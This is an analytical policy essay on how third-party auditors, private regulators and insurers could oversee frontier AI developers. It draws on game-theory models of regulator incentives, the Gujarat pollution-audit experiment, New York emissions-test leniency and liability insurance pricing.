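Even a complete chain would do little for frontier safety, because it only shows that people are competent to inspect management systems. A certifier could meet every requirement of ISO/IEC 42006 without employing anyone who can get a model to give instructions for making a pathogen. Most people who can do that learned it elsewhere, often at the developers. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who founded the research group it grew out of, had both worked on alignment and evaluation at OpenAI. In 2024 the US government put Christiano in charge of AI safety at its own institute. Specialist consultancies are another source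 of such people. Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, bought one, Gryphon Scientific, in 2024.

Hadfield and Clark hope that engineers who leave AI companies will found private regulators, but these engineers may still own shares in their old employer or hope to go back. Anthropic has proposed that evaluators have no financial interest in the developer and that individual reviewers have no major conflicts of interest. The field is so small that strict rules of this kind could exclude many of the people able to do the work.

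### How many auditors there are

The business groups that told California's legislature that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" also said the field lacked the resources for complex audits. They wanted auditors to have professional credentials and a duty of confidentiality, and to face legal and reputational consequences for misconduct. These demands are reasonable, but the groups used their letter to oppose a bill to register auditors, which would have supplied part of this missing framework.

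A country can have a large AI assurance industry but few people who can audit frontier developers. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, with about 12,500 employees. But "assurance" covers anyone who measures or vouches for the trustworthiness of an AI system, including companies that check their own, and independent firms make up a relatively small part of the market. Someone who tests a bank's lending software for bias may not know how to test whether a frontier model is hiding its abilities.

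It is also hard to tell which of these companies are competent. Certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but in September 2025 no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them. The government also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. The California letter was close to right if it meant that buyers have no dependable way to pick a competent auditor, though it was wrong if it meant that nobody sells AI audits.

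The European Union has a more formal system, but it is running late. The AI Act calls the outside certifiers of high-risk systems "notified bodies", because national authorities notify the Commission of those they approve. In the Digital Omnibus, legislators acknowledged that member states had been slow to set up the arrangements for approving them. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, complained that almost two years had passed "largely unused" and that approvals might not begin until early 2027. Medical AI has to comply from August 2028, so that would leave about a year and a half to approve the certifiers and have them assess the products.

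As a stopgap, the Digital Omnibus allows existing notified bodies for product safety to assess high-risk AI in the products they cover, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. To continue after that permission ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for such products apply, these bodies will need full approval under the AI Act. A body applying under several product laws can now submit a single application.

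BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* describes DEKRA, a German testing company, as the first body accredited to audit high-risk biometric AI under the EU AI Act. Accreditation alone does not make a company a notified body.

### Building a supply of auditors

The UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance: accrediting firms, certifying their processes and creating a profession for individuals. It decided to start with individuals. Firms sell such different services that one set of requirements probably wouldn't fit them all, and there are few standards to accredit them against. Certifying a process, such as a bias audit, could lead people to think experts agree on the right method when they don't. Certification can also be slow. Approval under the Common Criteria, a certification scheme for cybersecurity products, takes six months to a year on average, and frontier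 testing methods may change faster than that.

techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) says AI assurance still has no professional body and no agreed description of the skills it requires. Research by the government and the Alan Turing Institute found that AI auditors need to understand law, risk and effects on society as well as the technology. Firms mostly train auditors themselves, because useful courses are scarce and expensive. A consortium chaired by BCS, the British professional body for computing, started work in June 2026. In its first year it is supposed to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that different jobs require and list the information that auditors need from clients. A professional certificate could follow, probably for auditors first. techUK, a trade association, leads the consortium's industry group, so companies that build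 AI will have a say in what their auditors must know.

The government has also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods, particularly for highly capable AI. That is roughly $15 million, enough to buy 25 to 50 of the most limited frontier audits at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate. Spending it on methods is probably wiser than buying audits, because every auditor could use a better test for hidden abilities, and no single firm has much reason to pay for one that its rivals can copy.

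Anthropic has suggested that the US government publish standards for evaluators, explore licensing them and help new organisations get started. It also suggested funding evaluators from public money or a common fund, so that none depends on a particular developer. A register like the one proposed in California would help buyers find existing auditors but wouldn't train new ones.

Secondments between governments and evaluators could add skills on both sides. An official who spent a year at an evaluator would learn how a good test differs from a superficial one, and an evaluator's employee could bring recent experience to the government. Neither should then judge the firm they had just worked for, which would be difficult to arrange if there are only three firms. Auditors are of limited use without officials who can assess them, so a government with money for only one of the two should hire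 the officials first.

### Seven regulators in three countries

Many countries will never have enough experts to build all this themselves. Hadfield and Clark think regulatory markets could help them, because a private regulator can hold licences in several countries. In their example, facial recognition software must work equally well for different demographic groups. Seven private regulators offer to check it using three different methods, and three countries decide which regulators to trust.

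| Regulators | Method | Licence in A | Licence in B | Licence in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | Check that the training data represent the population | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4, 5 and 6 | Run statistical tests on samples of the software's results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Ask panels of people, similar to juries, to judge test cases | Yes | No | Yes |

Country B doesn't trust the panels, and Country C doesn't think good training data guarantee fair results. A company that hires Regulator 1 can sell in A and B, and one that hires Regulator 4 can sell in all three countries. Each country sets its own demographic targets. Regulator 4 might have to show that error rates differ between groups by no more than one percentage point in A and three in B. The company still saves money because it deals with one regulator and one method.

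Hadfield and Clark also imagine a company that hires Regulator 7, which gives it access to A and C, and then adds Regulator 6 to sell in B. But Regulator 6 is licensed in all three countries, so the company could drop Regulator 7 and save a fee. Companies that sell everywhere would tend to do this. Country A licenses seven regulators, but the largest companies would mostly choose among the three that are licensed everywhere. Regulator 7 would lose business because one country distrusted its method, even if that method was the best. This is a drawback in a system meant to encourage new methods, and it would be worse for frontier AI, where nearly every important customer sells worldwide.

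The arrangement does spare countries from having to agree on common rules. Governments began trying to harmonise their medical device rules in 1992 and gave up after twenty years without a common system.

Licensing the same regulators in several countries saves officials little work, however, because each country still has to assess every regulator that applies. Mutual recognition would save more, because Country B would accept a test that a private regulator in Country A had run against a common standard, instead of repeating it. The two countries would have to agree on the standard, and B would have to trust A's officials as well as A's regulators. If A's office is understaffed, any mistakes it makes will affect B too.

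### Relying on another country's oversight

Hadfield and Clark argue that a poorer country could profitably "free ride" on richer ones. In their example, Country B could look at the data Regulator 7 produces in Countries A and C, decide that its methods work after all, and license it without paying for its own investigation. B would keep its legal authority, so it could change its mind later.

This argument is sound for some risks. A model that can help somebody make a biological weapon is dangerous to people everywhere, and a safeguard that prevents this in one country usually protects the others too. Foreign experts can test the model over the internet, study its weights if the developer allows it, and inspect the developer's security at its offices. A second team in a poorer country would add little unless it had skills the first team lacked.

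A country that relies on foreign oversight should ask which version of the model the auditors tested and in which languages, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Yoruba. The richer country providing the oversight also decides how much risk is acceptable, but a country with few hospitals could suffer far more from the same disease outbreak.

The argument is much weaker for harm that depends on local use, such as errors by facial recognition software. Suppose auditors in Country A find that the software misidentifies 1 per cent of people. In Country B, 30 per cent of the population belongs to an ethnic group that hardly appeared in A's tests, and the software misidentifies 8 per cent of that group. B's overall error rate is then 3.1 per cent, and members of that group are eight times as likely as everyone else to be misidentified. Hadfield and Clark would rightly require the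 regulator to meet B's own demographic targets. B can use a foreign test method but can't rely on foreign results, so somebody in B has to set those targets, collect a fair sample of faces and check the regulator's results.

A foreign laboratory can test the general medical knowledge of a chatbot that advises nurses in rural clinics. But it takes people who speak the language and know the clinics to notice that the chatbot misunderstands a local word for fever, or recommends a drug that no clinic within a day's travel has in stock. Local lawyers have to judge whether its use of patients' records is legal. None of these people need to know how to train a frontier model, so a country with few AI specialists may already have many people who can do this work.

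Such a country may lack the power to inspect a foreign developer. Its officials can enter a local clinic or demand a local company's records if the law allows it, but they have no authority over a developer's offices abroad. They can make access to their market conditional on cooperation, though this threat is weak if the country is small. If a developer with revenue of $500 million earns 0.1 per cent of it there, leaving would lose it $500,000, about the price of one limited audit, so it might prefer to leave. Several small countries acting together would have a better chance of securing cooperation, and they could share one expert office. A government can also include a right to inspect in its contract when it buys an AI system for its own schools or hospitals.

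For risks that are the same everywhere, an international body could do some of the testing for countries that can't do it themselves. Finland and Norway, supported by 20 other countries and the EU, have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The US government opposes international regulation, so the body may struggle to get access to American developers.

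A country that trains its own auditors also has to give them a reason to report honestly. In the Indian state of Gujarat, local auditors knew the factories they inspected but misreported those factories' pollution until the auditors' incentives changed.

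## Who pays the private regulator, and how that changes what it finds

A developer that chooses and pays its private regulator can switch to a more lenient one. Suppose two regulators each charge $2 million, but the stricter one usually demands changes that delay a release by three weeks. If each week of delay costs the developer $10 million, hiring the strict regulator costs $32 million in all. The developer can sign with the other regulator next year without offering a bribe or even complaining, and the strict one will probably guess why. The American verification schemes have the same conflict of interest because, as AI Frontiers points out, developers would typically select and pay the IVOs that certify them.

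A government could step in and pay the regulators itself, but some ways of paying them work much better than others.

### Good and careless regulators

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) presents a mathematical model of a regulatory market in which a private regulator oversees two companies racing to develop a new AI capability. The regulator first decides whether to spend money on good testing. The companies see its choice before deciding how careful to be. A company can always develop safely, never do so, or do so only when the regulator has spent money on good testing.

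A reckless company skips precautions and works faster, but it may cause a disaster and lose the prize. In the main numerical example, the prize is worth 100 per period of safe development and precautions cost 1 per period. A reckless company works 1.5 times as fast, so for a reckless winner the prize is worth 150 per period, but it has a 60 per cent chance of disaster. Its expected payoff against a safe rival is therefore 40 per cent of 150, or 60. (The printed payoff table leaves the speed advantage out of this entry, although the thresholds in the same paper require it.)

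| | Safe company, no effective regulator | Reckless company, no effective regulator | Safe company, good regulator | Reckless company, good regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against a safe rival | 49 | 60 | 49 | 44 |
| Against a reckless rival | −1 | 30 | 39 | 19 |

Without an effective regulator, each company does better by being reckless, whatever its rival does, even though two safe companies would earn 49 each and two reckless ones only 30 each. Ignoring the small cost of precautions, the companies are jointly better off being safe when *p*, the chance that a reckless company avoids disaster, is below 1/*s*, where *s* is the speed advantage. But a company that thinks its rival equally likely to be safe or reckless will choose safety on its own only when *p* is below 1/(3*s*). With a speed advantage of 1.5, such companies would be jointly better off being safe but would not choose it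 on their own when the risk of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent.

A good regulator in this example catches 60 per cent of reckless companies. It slows each company it catches to half the safe speed, which leaves that company a one in three chance of beating a safe rival. If the regulator catches two reckless companies in the same race, neither wins anything. Against a safe rival, a reckless company now earns an average of 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 33.3, or 44, which is less than the 49 a safe company earns.

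More generally, a company with a safe rival has no reason to turn reckless if

½*V* − *c* > (1 − *d*)*psV* + *dV*φ/(1 + φ)

where *V* is the value of the prize per period, *c* is the cost of precautions, *d* is the chance that the regulator catches a reckless company, and φ is the speed at which a caught company may work, as a fraction of the safe speed. With the numbers above, *d* has to exceed about 41 per cent. If skipping precautions made a company twice as fast instead of 1.5 times, the regulator would have to catch about 66 per cent. A regulator can therefore be well short of perfect and still deter recklessness, but how far short depends on how much time a developer saves by cutting corners.

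Good testing costs money. Bova and colleagues assume that a good regulator earns 1 less than a careless one, which does no useful testing and catches nobody. If the government paid every regulator the same fee, the careless one would still earn 1 more, so the payment has to depend on something the government can observe.

### Paying for catches, or paying unless something slips through

Bova and colleagues compare two payment rules. Under a bounty, the government pays a regulator for catching a reckless company. Under a "vigilant incentive", it pays every regulator but takes the money back from any that lets a reckless company through. If good testing costs 1 and the government pays 2, regulators earn the following:

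| What companies do | Good regulator, bounty | Careless regulator, bounty | Good regulator, vigilant incentive | Careless regulator, vigilant incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never develop safely | +0.2 | 0 | −0.28 | 0 |
| Develop safely only under a good regulator | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Always develop safely | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |

In the paper's simulations, which use a payment of 1.2, bounties have almost no effect on anyone's behaviour, although paying only for results looks efficient. The bounty works at first, because while companies are reckless a good regulator collects 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, which covers its costs. But once companies see good testing, they start to behave, and the regulator has nobody to catch and loses 1. It then stops investing, and the companies go back to cutting corners.

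Under the vigilant incentive, a good regulator still earns 1 when companies behave because of it. A careless regulator facing the same companies earns nothing, since they turn reckless and it misses them. The payment has to exceed the extra cost of good testing, and would have to be larger still if careless regulators caught some companies too. Bova and colleagues divide the extra cost by 1 − *q*², where *q* is the careless regulator's detection rate, so a rate of one half would raise the minimum payment from 1 to about 1.33. The square apparently reflects a race between two companies, in which the regulator keeps its money only if it catches both. This condition is also why a good regulator loses 0.28 when companies are reckless regardless of the regulator.

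The last row of the table shows a weakness in the vigilant incentive. If companies are used to being safe, a careless regulator earns 2 and a good one earns 1, so regulators gradually become careless and some companies become reckless again. Bova and colleagues find that a government regulating directly, with the same detection rate, would deter more recklessness because it would never become careless. They still prefer the market because the government would also keep catching companies in cases where society would gain from speed, whereas private regulators would mostly have given up.

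That preference depends on an odd definition of society's gain, which the basic model treats as the sum of the companies' own payoffs. A disaster matters only because a company loses its prize. The paper therefore puts the optimal detection rate at about 60 per cent, above which regulators would start deterring recklessness that the companies would jointly prefer. For the same reason, Bova and colleagues expect a regulatory market to bring mainly overregulation in their illustration about large language models, which assumes a disaster risk of around 50 per cent and a fourfold speed advantage. Most people outside the industry would surely want more regulation of a technology with even odds of disaster. When the model includes harm to outsiders worth, say, 20 per cent of the benefit of having the technology early, the regulatory market improves welfare much more and overregulation matters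 less. That version is the relevant one for frontier AI, because the worst harms fall on outsiders.

### Somebody has to discover the misses

The vigilant incentive works only if the government finds out when a regulator has missed something, and in the model it always does. Suppose instead that the government discovers half of all misses. A careless regulator whose clients are reckless then keeps its payment of 2 half the time and earns 1 on average, the same as a good regulator. If the government discovers fewer than half, the careless regulator earns more.

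In general, the share of misses that the government discovers has to exceed the cost of good testing divided by the payment. A payment of 4 would lower the necessary share to 25 per cent, and a payment of 10 would lower it to 10 per cent. A government that finds few misses can therefore compensate by paying more, though much of that money may go to careless regulators, and no payment is large enough if the government finds no misses at all.

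Crashes would expose a regulator that overlooked dangerous driving software. But a model with weak safeguards against bioweapons might be in use for years without a terrorist trying to exploit them. The regulator that missed the weakness would keep every payment unless the government tested the model itself or heard about the problem from a rival regulator or a whistleblower. Bova and colleagues accept that the government has to monitor companies itself, and describe regulatory markets as a complement to that monitoring.

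The government also has to decide which misses to punish. Even a good regulator in the example misses 40 per cent of reckless companies, so a miss may be bad luck. If officials take the money back every time, good regulators could decide the business is too risky to enter. But forgiving every miss that a regulator can explain would encourage careless regulators to hire people who can write convincing explanations.

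The model also leaves out the conflict of interest, because it matches companies with regulators instead of letting them choose. Bova and colleagues expect that, in a real market, companies would pay more to regulators from whom they expect a favourable evaluation. The government would then have to pay more to reward good regulation. If a careless regulator could earn an extra 5 in fees, its financial advantage over a good regulator would grow from 1 to 6, and the government would have to pay the good regulator more than 6 to outweigh it. The extra fees could be large when a frontier developer faces a costly delay.

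### Fifty companies, or six

The simulations assume 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. Each player compares its earnings with another's and tends to copy whoever is doing better. Occasionally, one tries something new at random. Bova and colleagues then calculate how much time the market spends in each combination of behaviours. The journal version, *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), calls bounties "adversarial incentives" and also tests smaller markets. Cutting the auditors to about ten makes no difference, but cutting the AI companies to about ten weakens the benefit of paying auditors.

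Frontier AI has even fewer companies than that. With six developers and perhaps three private regulators, gradual imitation poorly describes what would happen, since each developer would have lawyers and strategists studying its regulator. But the case against bounties doesn't depend on imitation, because a single regulator that thinks one step ahead will see that good testing leaves it with nothing to catch. The same reasoning supports the vigilant incentive. A small market also lets developers and regulators bargain, threaten each other or collude, none of which the model covers.

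*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) also models users, who decide whether to adopt an AI system. Regulators receive funding when users adopt it. In the simplest version, this funding doesn't depend on whether regulators enforce the rules, so enforcement always leaves a regulator worse off by at least what it costs. Harsher punishment for companies doesn't help, because no regulator imposes it.

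Alalawi and colleagues try two solutions. Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers produces some safe development if the system isn't too risky for users, but it has the same flaw as a bounty, because the reward vanishes once everyone complies. The other solution is for users to avoid AI whenever its regulator has a bad reputation, so that they in effect take over the government's role in the vigilant incentive. If enforcement costs 1 and funding is worth 2, a careful regulator then earns 1 and a careless one earns nothing, even when every developer complies.

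That could work for a tutoring app, since bad tutoring hurts the people who choose it. It works less well for bioweapons, because a victim may never have used the model, and a terrorist who used it would prefer a careless regulator. Users also need reliable news about regulators. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds journalists and other commentators to fill that gap, and they can also investigate developers directly, which makes them a kind of soft regulation. *Trust or Check?* (2026) treats trust as a decision to check less often, and concludes that if users trust AI companies completely, the companies can shift more and more risk onto them.

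### The Gujarat experiment

These results are all mathematical, and the best field evidence comes from pollution audits in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an auditor they hire and pay themselves. The rules looked strict on paper. Auditors had to visit three times a year, the state's pollution board recertified audit teams every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

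Few people believed the pollution audits that plants paid for. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about $480 on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, should have cost about $800, so many auditors evidently didn't take all the measurements.

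Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on a two-year experiment covering all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left 240 under the old one. In the new system, they assigned an auditor to each plant at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually about ten days after the audit. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half received $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter received $700.

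The repeat readings showed that auditors under the old system understated pollution. For soot and other airborne particles, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Auditors put 73 per cent of plants just under the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it, but the engineers found only 19 per cent in that range. Presumably a reading that barely passed was less likely to attract attention than a very low one. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

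Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report compliance. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully for the plants in the new one, so better auditors volunteering for better-paid work can't explain the improvement. However, auditors in the new system still reported too many plants as just under the limit.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system than in the old. Capping the most extreme readings, which came from a few very dirty plants, reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14, but Duflo and colleagues had good reason to think those readings were genuine. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because the board seldom imposed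 severe penalties for smaller violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent when it was over ten times the limit.

The experiment tested all the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked also became more accurate at plants in the old system, which hints that the checks had an effect too. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher fees alone would have done much, because an unsupervised auditor could have kept the extra money or passed it back to the client.

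The bonus also avoided the problem that Bova and colleagues describe, because it rewarded accuracy rather than the number of violations found. An auditor could earn as much from a truthful report on a clean plant as from one on a heavily polluting plant. A bounty for violations would have given auditors a reason to neglect plants that had cleaned up, or to invent violations there.

### What competition did to emissions tests

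New York State licenses private garages to test cars for excessive emissions, and drivers choose where to go. The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't compete on price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests from 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010 and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars.

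Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, raised the pass rate by roughly 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for the car's age, model, mileage and neighbourhood. Only about 7 per cent of cars failed, so Bennett and colleagues estimate that one more competitor leads a garage to pass about one in every hundred cars that should fail. The first competitor had about three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising until there were about six competitors.

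Bennett and colleagues did not assign competitors to garages at random, so other differences between busy and quiet neighbourhoods could explain the pattern. But several comparisons point to cheating. Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Competition had little effect on pass rates for cars built from 2001 onwards, whose results were harder to fake because the test allowed fewer missing readings from the car's computer. Competition also had no clear effect on pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages.

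The garages had good reason to be lenient. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to come back the next year, and a garage that lost a customer over an $11 test could also lose servicing and repairs worth more than $2,200 a year. New garages responded to competition several times as strongly as established ones, probably because they had few regular customers and could not attract more by cutting the price.

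This happened even though the state was auditing garages. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, which, along with customers' complaints, led it to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109. Stricter standards may not solve the problem either. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

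The parallel with frontier AI is worrying because every private regulator would be new and would get a much larger share of its business from each developer than a garage gets from one driver. Going from one regulator to two may be especially risky. Hadfield and Clark want regulators to compete so that they have a reason to invent better tests. Bennett and colleagues' results show that competition can also encourage leniency when the customer wants it and the government can't easily detect it, though they don't show that competition fails to produce better tests.

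### Which remedies could work for AI

A ban on fees that depend on an IVO's findings, like the one in California's SB 813, would not be enough. New York garages charged the same whether a car passed or failed inspection, but they were still lenient to keep their customers. The repair trade suggests that it would matter more to bar private regulators from selling consulting, software or other services to the developers they oversee.

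Compulsory rotation has a similar record. Gujarat limited audit firms to three years at a plant, but the firms still filed false reports. Rotation gives a regulator less to gain from pleasing its current client, but a reputation for leniency still helps it win the next one. With only six developers, every potential client would quickly hear about a strict regulator. A new regulator might at least notice what the old one overlooked, but rotation is expensive when the newcomer has to spend months learning how a developer trains and tests its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor must learn a complicated client, which seems right for frontier AI.

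Having the state assign regulators goes further, because a developer that can't choose its regulator can't shop for a lenient one. Assignment was part of the package that worked in Gujarat. But it gives up much of the market, because private regulators would have to compete for the government's approval instead of for developers. That could be an improvement if the government gave more work to those that found more problems at reasonable cost. If officials couldn't judge the work, they might reward good presentations or political connections. A government could compromise by letting each developer choose its main regulator and assigning a second one to repeat some of the main regulator's work, though the main regulator would still want to keep its client.

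Pooled funding would prevent a developer from punishing a strict regulator by cutting its fees. If six developers each paid $5 million a year into a common fund, the government would have $30 million to spend on oversight and could set fees high enough to cover proper testing. The fund would also have to pay for computing, or the law would have to require developers to supply it. An evaluator that relies on donated credits, as METR did at OpenAI, still depends on the developer's goodwill. The Gujarat experiment did not test whether an industry that pays a levy would lobby to keep the fund small, because the money in its central fund came from supporters of the research.

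Assigning auditors to developers and paying them from a pooled fund can still produce poor oversight. A regulator with a guaranteed client and a flat fee has little reason to be lenient, but it also has little reason to work hard. In Bova and colleagues' model, a careless regulator paid this way always comes out ahead because it saves the cost of good testing. Gujarat's auditors had more reason to be careful because they knew someone might repeat their readings, but those checks are the hardest part of the reform to copy.

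Repeat checks are affordable. If six developers each had two $2 million audits a year, repeating a fifth of them would mean two or three extra audits a year, for about $5 million. But with three private regulators, the government would check each one less than once a year on average, so it would need a long time to tell a careless regulator from an unlucky one. In Gujarat, by contrast, each auditor produced many readings that an engineer could repeat in a short visit.

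Interpreting the results would be harder still. If two engineers measure the same chimney in the same way and get very different numbers, that suggests one of them made a mistake or lied. But two skilled red teams can attack the same model for a month and find different weaknesses without either being careless. The developer may also have changed the model between the two audits.

But parts of an AI audit can be repeated cheaply. The government could keep a secure copy of the tested model and rerun a sample of the regulator's recorded tests. This would catch a regulator that made up its results, which was the main problem in Gujarat, but it would miss one that ran easy tests and reported the results honestly.

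The government could catch that regulator by planting problems for it to find. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A developer could help the government hide weaknesses in a test copy of its model without telling the regulator. If the regulator found 6 out of 10, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 26 to 88 per cent. If it found 30 out of 50, the range would narrow to about 45 to 74 per cent, provided the weaknesses were different enough from each other. Planting 50 weaknesses in one model would cost far less than ordering 50 repeat audits. The main drawback is that officials can plant only the kinds of weakness they already know about, so a regulator might become very good at finding those and nothing else.

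If a government can't afford every reform, it should fund these checks first, because without them it has no good way to decide which regulators deserve more work or their money back. It also has to act on the results. Gujarat's moderately polluting plants changed little when their audits became more truthful, because the board rarely punished them severely. A frontier developer would have just as little reason to fix a problem if it expected an honest report to have no consequences.

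## How insurers would price and police AI developers

An insurer should need less outside checking than Gujarat's auditors did, because it has to pay if it overlooks a danger. When it sells liability cover to an AI developer, it promises to pay the people the developer harms, up to the policy limit. Underwriting is the process of deciding whether to cover a client, at what price and on what conditions. People who want insurers to oversee AI hope that this process will make developers more careful.

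### What an insurer can do

An insurer's bluntest tool is to refuse cover. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives an example from shipping. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Nearly all major oil ports require ships to be insured, so shipowners stopped taking the cargo and Iran's exports plummeted. Refusing cover has much less effect when a company can operate without it, as frontier developers mostly can.

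An insurer that does offer cover can require precautions, such as outside red-teaming before every release, and refuse to pay a claim if the developer ignored them. It can inspect the developer before and during the policy and charge more if it finds problems. It can also exclude a particular danger, but then it has no reason to care whether the developer prevents it.

Insurers sometimes pay for safety research too. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, uses house fires to explain why. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant gets nothing for the protection this gives the neighbours, while an insurer that covers the whole street gains from every house saved. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up behind the AIUC-1 standard, though he did the research before joining.

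Insurers could fund better safety tests for AI. If a better test for hidden abilities cost $500,000 and saved $200,000 in expected claims per developer, an insurer with one client would not pay for it, but an insurer with four would save a net $300,000. However, rival insurers could copy the test for free, so each might wait for another to develop it. American car insurers avoided this problem by jointly funding the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which has crash-tested cars for decades.

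Sharing records of past losses would help insurers set prices, but frontier AI would produce few losses to record. If six developers each had a 2 per cent chance of a large claim in any year, insurers would see about one claim every eight years. They would learn faster from near misses, which developers have less reason to disclose.

### When a lower premium pays for a safeguard

If a developer has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a $20 million loss that its policy covers, the insurer expects to pay 0.02 × $20 million, or $400,000 a year. A safeguard that cuts the chance to 1 per cent would reduce that to $200,000. If the insurer passes on the whole saving, the developer gains as long as the safeguard costs less than $200,000 a year. If the insurer keeps half the saving as profit, that limit falls to $100,000.

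A safeguard with a one-off cost of $500,000 would take two and a half years to pay for itself, even with the full discount, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

The insurer can offer a discount for the safeguard only if it can tell whether the safeguard is in place. Otherwise it would have to charge the same premium either way, and the developer would pay for the safeguard and get no discount. Insurance could then make the developer less careful than it would be without insurance, which is the moral hazard that inspections are supposed to prevent. An uninsured developer that could afford to pay the $20 million would save $200,000 a year on average by halving the risk, but if it were insured, the insurer would get that saving.

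Poor information also causes adverse selection, in which the riskiest clients are the keenest to buy cover. Suppose half of all developers are careful and have a 1 per cent chance of the $20 million loss, while the other half are careless and have a 2 per cent chance. An insurer that can't distinguish them might charge everyone the average expected loss of $300,000. Careful developers would then be paying $100,000 more than their expected loss, so some would drop their cover. Most of the remaining clients would be careless, and the insurer would have to raise its price towards $400,000.

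Even an insurer that could observe everything a developer does would only restore the incentive the developer would have if it were uninsured and able to pay for the harm it caused. Insurance therefore makes developers safer only if they were not careful enough to begin with. Trout thinks they are not careful enough, because they are racing for an enormous market and their competitors benefit from much of their safety research. He also argues that young companies tend to neglect rare disasters. If a developer believes its risk is 0.1 per cent, halving it seems worth only $10,000 a year. An insurer that puts the risk at 2 per cent could offer a $200,000 discount for halving it and so persuade the developer to act.

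That helps only if the insurer's estimate is better than the developer's. Trout points to nuclear power, where insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident per 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. The insurers were roughly right, despite having very little data. This is good evidence that insurers can price a new technology, but a reactor changes much less over its life than a frontier developer's models do in a year.

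AI is also difficult to price because losses vary so widely that their average is of little use to an underwriter. CSIS reports that false content from AI has led to losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, over an Air Canada chatbot, to $25 million, which the engineering firm Arup lost to a fraudster using deepfakes. In June 2026 Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, concluded that insurers could not properly evaluate frontier models and had to "price uncertainty rather than risk", because developers restrict access to the most capable models and many public tests have become too easy.

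Insurers could fall back on crude measures, such as a developer's revenue or its number of users. Trout argues that this would still discourage reckless growth, because premiums would rise as a developer deployed its models more widely. But such a premium would work like a tax on AI, because a developer could not lower it by installing better safeguards.

### The case for compulsory cover

An essay in AI Frontiers, also published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that the law require developers to carry liability insurance, because a bad assessment would cost the insurer its own money. An insurer that charged $200,000 for the risk in the earlier example to win a client would lose $200,000 a year on average. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has also called for compulsory insurance, modelled on the rules for nuclear power.

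This is an advantage over an auditor with nothing at stake, but insurers compete for customers too. The underpriced policy has about a 90 per cent chance of going five years without a claim. In that time the insurer would collect $1 million in premiums and appear to make a healthy profit, while a stricter competitor lost business. The managers who sold the policy might have collected their bonuses and left before the first claim. Frequent small claims expose bad underwriting quickly, but the disasters that worry people most about frontier AI are rare, so an insurer can underprice them for years before anyone notices.

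The regulators who license insurers could require them to hold more capital behind such policies. To decide how much, regulators would need their own estimate of the risk, so the government would still need people who understand frontier models. CSIS notes that state insurance regulators oversee solvency and consumer protection and generally don't tell insurers which risks to take on.

If the law required only "liability insurance", a developer could also comply by buying a cheap policy that excluded biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The law would have to specify which harms the policy must cover and for how much, and what happens if nobody will sell one. Forbidding an uninsurable developer from operating would give insurers a veto over frontier AI, while exempting it would remove the threat that makes compulsory insurance useful.

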